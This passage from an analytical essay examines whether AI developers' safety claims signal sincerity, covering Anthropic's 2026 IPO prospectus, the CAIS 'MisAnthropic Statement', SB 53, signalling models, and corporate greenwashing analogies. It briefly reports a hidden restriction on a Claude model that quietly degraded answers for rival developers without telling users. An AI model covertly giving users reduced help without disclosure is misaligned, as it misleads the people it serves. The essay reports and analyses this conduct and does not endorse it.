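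An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026 that the commission had an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers under way. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry is not an accusation, but it could raise *q* even if it never leads to a penalty, because the FTC can compel companies to produce internal documents.

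Securities law protects investors, but courts have been fairly lenient about companies' general statements. Goldman Sachs had told shareholders that "integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business." When its share price fell after fraud charges in 2010, shareholders sued. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the generic nature of such statements was relevant to whether they had affected the share price, and in 2023 an appeals court ended the class action.

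A sweeping claim can still lead to legal action. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Boeing already knew of a safety problem in the flight-control software and was planning to fix it. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations, about 1% of the more than $20 billion that the grounding of the aircraft cost the company.

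California's SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also comply with their own published safety frameworks. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

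The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. A finding by the state's attorney general could do more damage than the fine, but only if customers and staff cared about it.

Making a framework binding also gives developers a reason to put less in it. Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework," which contains nothing binding on the internal use of models. Anthropic would still break the law if it lied about its risk management in the Responsible Scaling Policy. But a developer that keeps its more ambitious promises out of the binding framework can probably abandon them without a fine.

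The same incentive applies to ordinary advertising, and it affects sincere developers too, because they make mistakes. Suppose a specific claim earns 6, and being caught in a false one costs 20. An insincere developer has a 50% chance of being caught, so its expected cost is 10. A sincere developer has a 5% chance of making a false claim by accident, so its expected cost is 1. A vague claim carries no legal risk for either. As before, doing the work has a net cost of 4 for the sincere developer, and the insincere one pays 1 for appearances.

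| Claim | Return | Sincere developer's gain | Insincere developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| Vague, and the audience hardly minds | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Vague, and the audience discounts it | 4 | 0 | 3 |

If vague claims earn 5.5, both developers prefer them and the audience can't tell which developer is sincere. If vague claims earn only 4, the sincere developer makes the specific claim and the insincere one stays vague. The law can therefore help the audience tell the two apart, but only if the audience insists on specific claims.

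Liability is also limited to what the developer can pay. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. A $10 billion judgment would be a significant loss for a company with $131 billion in cash, but the company could not pay for $5 trillion of damage, so damage beyond what it can pay adds nothing to its *L*.

Safety warnings can become evidence in court. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk that people will lose control of AI. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reports that the complaint quotes leading figures from all five companies acknowledging severe threats. The plaintiffs treat Anthropic much like Meta, which has never had a comparable safety brand.

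### How Anthropic presented safety to investors

Anthropic exposed itself to a stricter rule by selling shares to the public. A buyer can sue a company over a material falsehood in the registration document for a share sale without proving that the company meant to deceive. If the exposure of a false safety statement pushed the shares 20% below the offer price, buyers in an $81.3 billion sale would have lost about $16 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something else had caused part of the fall. *L* can therefore be very large for specific statements in a prospectus.

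Companies protect themselves by warning investors at length, because courts are more forgiving of optimistic statements accompanied by specific warnings. Boston 25 News counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's October prospectus, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic has more unusual risks to describe, but the length of its warnings is poor evidence that the company is conscientious, because companies rarely get into legal trouble for warning too much.

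The founders' letter that opens the prospectus called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization," founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The prospectus contains fewer firm commitments than the letter might suggest. As thezvi reads it, the company will host outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. This could reassure an investor worried about another unilateral pause.

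Anthropic also presented recursive self-improvement as a strength. Mint reported that the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the same document, Anthropic warned that models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

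The prospectus shows that Anthropic expects to profit from a process it considers dangerous. Critics see hypocrisy in this, but investors are entitled to know a company's strategy, and hiding it would have been worse. Whether the strategy is reckless depends on whether Anthropic is right that someone less careful would otherwise get there first.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before trading began, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules.

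The National counted at least 80 signatories at first, and CAIS later reported more than 1,000. Early signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed.

The Center for AI Safety presented its statement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) as a challenge to the company's safety branding. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the organization backed the accusation with three charges: that Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

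The charge about pledges is accurate in substance, but the signatories were wrong to use the word "quietly" for the February revision, which Anthropic published and Kaplan defended in the press. The charge about lobbying is partly right, given Anthropic's mixed record on state bills and its leaked federal draft.

There is better evidence that safety branding attracts employees than that it attracts investors. Experiments on other employers show that applicants respond to good intentions, and some of Anthropic's staff joined for the mission. Investors quoted around the sale mostly talked about growth. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an early investor, recommended the shares as one of the best ways to invest in AI applications, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A reputation for safety could still attract investors indirectly,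 by suggesting a lower risk of lawsuits or by helping to recruit the researchers who produce the growth.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, another signatory, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones." He told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improving AI in public but boast of it to prospective investors in private. The boast, however, was in a public filing.

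Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The researcher Nathan Lambert told Gizmodo that he found the text too strong, and Exame pointed out that the statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Mary Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, which is involved in disputes over training AI on books.

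The breadth of the coalition is also less informative than it looks. A supporter of faster AI may sign because of Anthropic's lobbying, and a supporter of a pause because of its part in the AI race, without either accepting the other's reason. The description "not a safe AI company" also doesn't imply that Anthropic is less safe than other developers, since even the most careful developer could deserve it.

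Silence from other critics is hard to interpret. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, said that some organizations agreed in private but feared for their relationships or funding. His organization exaggerates when it describes Anthropic's leaders as "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety work, since Jaan Tallinn and others fund it too. But the worry about funding will probably grow, because Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so the pledges come to about $120 billion. Researchers who hope for some of that money may look less hard for faults, which lowers *q*, or complain less about those they find, which lowers *L*.

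### What the share price can show

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the company raised another $26 billion privately. NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?* reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the sale price, while the Nasdaq fell 2.3%.

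The share price doesn't show whether the damage to its reputation for safety cost Anthropic money, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched if the company had kept its promise to pause and the statement had never appeared. If the damage lowered the company's value by 2%, the loss would be about $30 billion at the offer price, or $1.66 a share. That would be hard to detect in a price that fell by more than $17 from its peak on the first day alone.

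Other influences were much larger. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, then at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and at $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy shares because they are in an index, could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. One analyst thought some other buyers simply did not want to miss out.

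Investors had also known since February that the promise was gone, so their estimates already included any damage from the revision before the statement appeared. Many may have disagreed with the signatories. If so, the reputation had not been lost, and the price could not show what losing it would cost.

Even a perfect measure of the market's reaction would combine two effects. Suppose dropping the promise adds $40 billion to the company's value by removing the risk of an expensive pause, but subtracts $30 billion by damaging trust. The company's value would rise by $10 billion despite the large loss from damaged trust. The share price should rise if investors mainly saw the promise as a threat to their profits.

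Now that the shares trade daily, researchers can see how the price responds when a safety failure unexpectedly becomes public. The method is crude for a company this large. If the price typically moves 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market, a reaction to one failure would have to reach about 6%, or $90 billion at the offer price, to stand out. Investors could force little change by voting, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Unhappy shareholders can sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay its staff in stock.

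## Can claims be cheaper for insincere developers? The argument for a reversed signal

Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though the company had dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that a developer can abandon an ambitious promise without losing much. If so, ambitious promises may appeal most to developers that don't expect to keep them. Such a developer only has to consider the risk of getting caught, and can ignore the burden of keeping the promise, which a sincere developer has to take into account.

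A *reversed signal* is a claim that insincere developers are more likely to make than sincere ones, so that it counts against whoever makes it. The argument that safety claims are reversed signals has five premises:

1. Safety claims bring private returns.
2. An insincere developer can collect those returns.
3. It avoids most of the cost of doing what it claims.
4. Outsiders are unlikely to expose it, or it would lose little if they did.
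5. Some sincere developers therefore stay silent or hedge.

The evidence that safety branding brings private returns is good for hiring and weaker for sales, and a hostile government can make the political return negative. Burbano's experiments suggest that an insincere employer can get at least part of the return in hiring, though it may lose recruits who find its safety program empty. There is less evidence from AI developers on the argument's other premises, but evidence from older industries helps fill the gap.

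### When only the insincere developer makes the claim

In the two-type model, the sincere developer pays *k* = 10 for work that it values at *v* = 6, so it needs a return of at least 4. If the chance of discovery falls from 20% to 10%, the insincere developer's minimum return falls from 5 to 3.

| Private return *R* | Sincere developer's gain | Insincere developer's gain | Who claims |
|---|---|---|---|
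| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Neither |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Only the insincere developer |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Both |

At a return of 3.5, an audience that knew these numbers should treat the claim as proof of insincerity. But the reversal happens only at returns between 3 and 4, and it disappears if the chance of discovery is above 15%.

The range is much wider for a promise that would cost a lot to keep. Suppose keeping a promise to pause would cost 40, and the sincere developer values pausing at only 6 because its rivals would carry on. It would need a return of 34 to make the promise. The insincere developer does not intend to pause, so it still needs only 3. If the rivals agreed to pause as well, the sincere developer might value the pause at 45, and it would then make the promise without any reward.

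When *v* exceeds *k*, as in that last case, a sincere developer would do the work without being asked and has no reason to hide it. The reversal therefore undermines only promises that would leave even a sincere developer worse off if kept, such as a promise to pause unilaterally.

Sincere developers may also differ in how much they value the work. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers are sincere, and 100 of them value the work at 12 while the other 200 value it at 6. At a return of 3.5, those 100 and all 700 insincere developers make the claim, and the other 200 stay silent. An applicant who hears the claim should then lower their estimate that the developer is sincere from 30% to 12.5%. If all 300 valued the work at 12, every developer would make the claim and the estimate would stay at 30%.

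### What happens when the audience works it out

The strongest objection to this argument is that the return on a safety claim comes from people who believe it. If those people want developers to be sincere and realize that mostly insincere developers make the claim, they should instead reward developers who stay silent.

If *W* is again the value of being thought certainly sincere, the return on a claim is

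*R* = *W* × (belief after a claim − belief after silence)

In the example with 1,000 developers, those beliefs are 12.5% and 100%. If *W* is 20, the return is 20 × (0.125 − 1) = −17.5, so insincere developers stop making the claim. Changing *W* would not preserve the reversal, because a claim that counts against a developer always has a negative return when the audience pays for sincerity and draws the right conclusion from the claim.

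Once insincere developers stop making the claim, it becomes believable again, and some of them resume. In this example, the process can settle with about a fifth of insincere developers making the claim. Their return is then 3, just enough to cover their costs. Hearing the claim should raise an applicant's estimate from 30% to about 41%, so it is now a weak signal in the ordinary direction.

A reversed signal can last if the people paying for it are naive or want something other than sincerity. A bank that treats a promise to pause as a sign of reliability may keep paying whether or not the developer means to pause. If such customers provide the whole return of 3.5, a job applicant could correctly take the promise as a sign of insincerity without affecting what the bank pays.

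Even so, the applicants' distrust might end the reversal. The insincere developer gains only 0.5 from the claim, so it would drop the claim if distrust raised its wage bill by more than that. The reversal lasts only if the people who recognize the claim as insincere have little power over the developer.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

A voluntary program in the American chemical industry offers some evidence on whether poor performers make such claims. After an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public came to distrust the whole industry, and favorable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes, and required every member to adopt them. Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes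 only in industries that people consider untrustworthy, unable to control themselves, or inherently unsafe.

The codes contained more than 100 management practices but let companies choose their own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." A company could therefore appear to comply with little effort and was unlikely to be exposed.

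King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and line of business. Program members were dirtier than similar companies and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. They were also larger and better known.

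Companies had not necessarily joined because they were dirty, so this pattern may not be a reversed signal, even though it looks like one. Many already belonged to the trade association when it introduced the program, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. And a sincere company with dirty plants would have had the most to learn from the program.

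The members' later conduct is more relevant. In one analysis, they improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their industries. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the program did not make members improve faster, but weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

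The finding prompted the industry to overhaul the program, according to Michigan Ross, a business school. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry cited a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's program, which the researcher Joseph Rees considered highly successful. Fewer companies took part, they competed less, and a federal regulator backed the program. The industry's institute twice gave its assessments of plants to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

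AI safety frameworks resemble the early chemical codes in that developers set many of their own thresholds. However, some developers now accept outside review, and California can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. A study like this one would be hard to repeat for AI because there are only a few leading developers and no official measure of the risk each one creates.

### Companies that report only good news

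Electric utilities are a closer match to the reversed case. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) describes research by Kim and Lyon on a federal program for voluntary reporting of greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003, utilities in the program reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the program reduced their emissions. Participants could do this legally because the program let them report on a successful project and leave out the company's total.

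An observer who treated participation as a bad sign about a utility would have been right on average, but that doesn't prove that participants were insincere. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* reports that growing companies, and those seeking approval for new projects, were more likely to exaggerate their environmental record. Growth may have raised their emissions and given them more reason to advertise. Similarly, a fast-growing AI developer could truthfully announce a better safeguard while the total risk from its models increased.

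Other evidence shows that exaggeration is common, but not that those who exaggerate are worse than those who don't. The marketing firm Terrachoice examined 1,018 products with environmental claims in 2007 and concluded that all but one made false or potentially misleading claims. The most common fault, found in 57% of the products, was to stress one good attribute and ignore other important ones. A shopper could learn little from this about whether products without such claims were any greener.

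Scrutiny can reduce exaggeration. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes a study of companies that reported many minor environmental indicators but omitted the most important ones. How much companies did this depended largely on the spread of transparency norms and attention from civil society. In the model, such attention raises *q* and so makes a reversal less likely.

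But scrutiny can also lead companies with good prospects to say nothing. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two projects, each of which succeeds with probability *r*. Managers know the result of each project with probability *θ*. They cannot lie, but they can leave out a failure. If they report one success and nothing about the other project, activists may investigate and punish them for hiding something.

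If there is no penalty, a company with one success and one failure reports only the success. If the expected penalty is larger than anything it could gain by hiding the failure, it reports either both results or neither. It stays silent when

*r* > 1 / (2 − *θ*)

If managers know half of their results (*θ* = 0.5), the threshold is 67%, and a company with an 80% chance of success on each project reports nothing. Investors already expect it to do well, so admitting a failure would hurt it, and its silence is believable because managers often don't know the results. If managers know 90% of the results, the threshold rises to 91%, and the same company reports both.

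The model only partly supports the premise that sincere developers go quiet, because its silent company is hiding a failure. A company that knows only of successes always reports them. The model does suggest a remedy, which is to legally require AI developers to test their systems thoroughly, so that a developer that published nothing could no longer pass off its silence as ignorance.

### Companies that hide their good deeds

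Some companies with good records do keep quiet about them. *Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017) studied companies that, to avoid looking hypocritical, withheld their membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a certification that recognizes the top 10% of companies in each industry. The study covered 18 years of data on thousands of companies, according to *Green hush campaigns against sustainable businesses cause them to go silent*. Companies became less likely to publicize their membership when they faced threats to their reputation, such as boycotts or protests.

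An outside body had certified these companies, so they weren't staying silent simply to hide poor work. The result is good evidence that a company can do creditable work and choose not to publicize it. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a company can earn a place on an index for purely commercial reasons.

The fear of looking hypocritical has some basis. Lyon and Maxwell recall that activists denounced the oil company BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, but paid less attention to Exxon, which openly doubted the problem. Carlos and Lewis warn in a summary of their research that campaigners who monitor companies may stifle the practices they want to encourage. Anthropic could face the same problem, since critics have challenged its safety brand more directly than any other developer's.

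Concern about investors can also lead companies to play down their good deeds. The University of Michigan reports that utilities with low profits were more likely to understate their environmental achievements in states with deregulated markets, where competition was stronger. Thomas Lyon's explanation was that green projects often cost money and the market may penalize them. *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) examines why a company might go further and lower its performance after a good rating for social responsibility. An AI developer that has just sold shares to the public might likewise avoid advertising a safety measure that reduced its profits.

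AI developers sometimes keep quiet about safety work. The public learned of Anthropic's month-long training delay only from its share prospectus. But one case doesn't show that sincere developers are quieter than insincere ones, and Anthropic has generally not been quiet about safety.

Developers probably hedge more often than they stay silent. A developer that intends to keep its word has a reason to promise only what it can deliver, so a cautious promise may indicate a more sincere developer than a bold promise would. By this reasoning, Anthropic might have dropped its promise to pause because it took the promise seriously and no longer expected to keep it. But an insincere developer would also have dropped the promise once it threatened the developer's interests. Because the revision fits both explanations, outsiders would learn more from whether the company keeps the weaker promise when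 doing so goes against its interests.

### Why reassurance costs honest senders too

Governments face a similar difficulty when they try to convince others that they are peaceful. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) compares this with making threats. A government that means to fight loses nothing by saying so publicly, while a bluffing government risks embarrassment if it backs down. Peaceful governments can rarely prove their intentions without losing something. If they cut their armed forces, they become more vulnerable to third countries, even though they never planned to attack anyone.

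Peaceful governments therefore tend to send weaker signals, which hostile governments can copy. A developer considering a pause has the same problem, because pausing would expose even a sincere developer to its rivals.

Changes in power make reassurance harder still. While a rising country is weak, it may cooperate only because stronger countries could hold it back. Yoder writes that in the early 2000s American observers could not tell whether China's cooperation would continue once it was strong. Anthropic made its promise to pause in 2023, when it was much smaller and more dependent on goodwill, and dropped it as it was becoming a market leader. An insincere developer would be expected to act this way, but a sincere one whose circumstances had changed might have done the same.

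A well-meaning country may also let a stronger one pay for things that benefit both. In the late 19th century, for example, Britain struggled to judge whether the protectionist United States would support open trade once it was more powerful. A small, sincere AI developer might similarly rely on safety research published by a larger one, and outsiders could mistake this for indifference to safety.

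Yoder also cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or did not punish them at all. If customers and employees react the same way, a developer can break a promise of restraint with little penalty, as the mild response to Anthropic's revision suggests.

Yoder's analysis supports only part of the argument for a reversed signal. It explains why honest senders hold back and why dishonest ones can imitate them, but the usual result would be pooling, in which both send the same message. A reversal would require dishonest senders to make the claim more often than honest ones.

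### Whether lasting reputations favor the sincere

One reply to the argument is that a sincere developer earns more from its claims because its reputation lasts. Suppose a safety program has a one-time net cost of 4 for a sincere developer and creates a reputation worth 1 a year. Over ten years, the developer gains 6. An insincere developer spends 1 on appearances, earns 1 a year for three years until it is exposed, and then loses 2. It breaks even, so the claim is worth more to the sincere developer.

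The reply fails if both developers care only about the next three years, perhaps because they expect AI to transform their business by then. The sincere developer collects 3 and loses 1 overall, while the insincere developer gains 2 if it expects to be exposed only after that period. A developer that believes powerful AI is close therefore has less reason to value a long-term reputation, and this belief is common among the developers that make the strongest safety claims.

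A lasting reputation also doesn't help with recurring costs. If the safety work has a net cost of 4 every year and the reputation earns 3.5, a sincere developer loses money every year it keeps its promise, unless the reputation becomes more valuable over time. This may happen in recruitment, where one respected researcher attracts others, but is less likely among customers who stop relying on a reputation once they have tested the product.

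### The race to the top

Another reply is that a developer's motives don't matter if safety is profitable. In the "race to the top" that Anthropic wants, developers would have to compete on safety, so even an insincere one would improve its safeguards.

The chemical industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half during the period King and Lenox studied, and the industry improved faster after the Responsible Care program began. Most of the acceleration came from companies outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to non-members, which would mean that a weak safety program can improve rivals' conduct even if it does little for its own members. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

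AI developers have also copied some of each other's safety measures, such as publishing safety frameworks, but Anthropic's rivals did not copy its promise to pause unilaterally.

The difference may depend on what audiences can check. Suppose a safety program costs 10, with 6 spent on work that outsiders can see and 4 on work they can't. If the reward is large enough, competition should push even an insincere developer to spend the 6. That would be much better than a policy page that costs 1, but the developer would still skip the work that outsiders can't see. Outsiders are largely unable to check commitments about future emergencies.

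A race to the top could therefore make AI much safer without making safety claims better evidence of sincerity. That might be enough for a buyer who wants reliability, but not for a legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary restraint.

### When the developer believes its own claims

The argument for a reversed signal assumes that outsiders should mainly fear insincerity. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Thompson (2026) worries instead about sincere belief. He thinks Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company believes them. In his view, its leaders consider themselves the only people worried enough about superintelligence to build it, and this belief lets them excuse decisions that are also good for business.

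His best example is a hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said it would limit the model's usefulness for developing rival frontier language models, without telling the affected users. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it was concerned that the model could speed up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards. It soon backed down and said Fable would openly hand such requests to an older model.

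Reece (2026) quotes an earlier post in which Thompson says that a business analyst sees a decision to cut off competitors, while Anthropic's employees and supporters see a regrettable safety measure. Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose the restriction is worth 8 to a developer because it slows down rivals, and costs 1 in lost sales. An insincere developer would impose it for the net gain of 7, and a sincere one would gain the same amount while believing it was protecting the public. Outsiders couldn't tell the two apart, and rivals and their customers would be harmed in either case.

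Sincerity might even make such decisions easier. Employees who would object to an openly selfish policy may accept the same policy if they think it reduces risk. Thompson contrasts the unity at Anthropic with the internal conflicts at OpenAI, and compares Anthropic with Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users. He adds that those decisions often were good for users.

Thompson goes too far when he writes that all of Anthropic's safety policies happen to be great for business. The 30-day data requirement and the biological safeguards frustrated customers. He also imagined that Anthropic might use safety to justify training on the stored data, but by September the company had moved in the other direction.

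His argument still exposes a gap in the two-type model, where *v* is what the safety work is worth to a sincere developer. The public cares how much the work reduces risk, and a sincere developer can misjudge that, especially when a mistake would be profitable. Outsiders could look for this bias by comparing measures that Anthropic considers about equally useful for safety. If it regularly adopted the profitable ones and found reasons to postpone the expensive ones, its sincerity would give them little reassurance.
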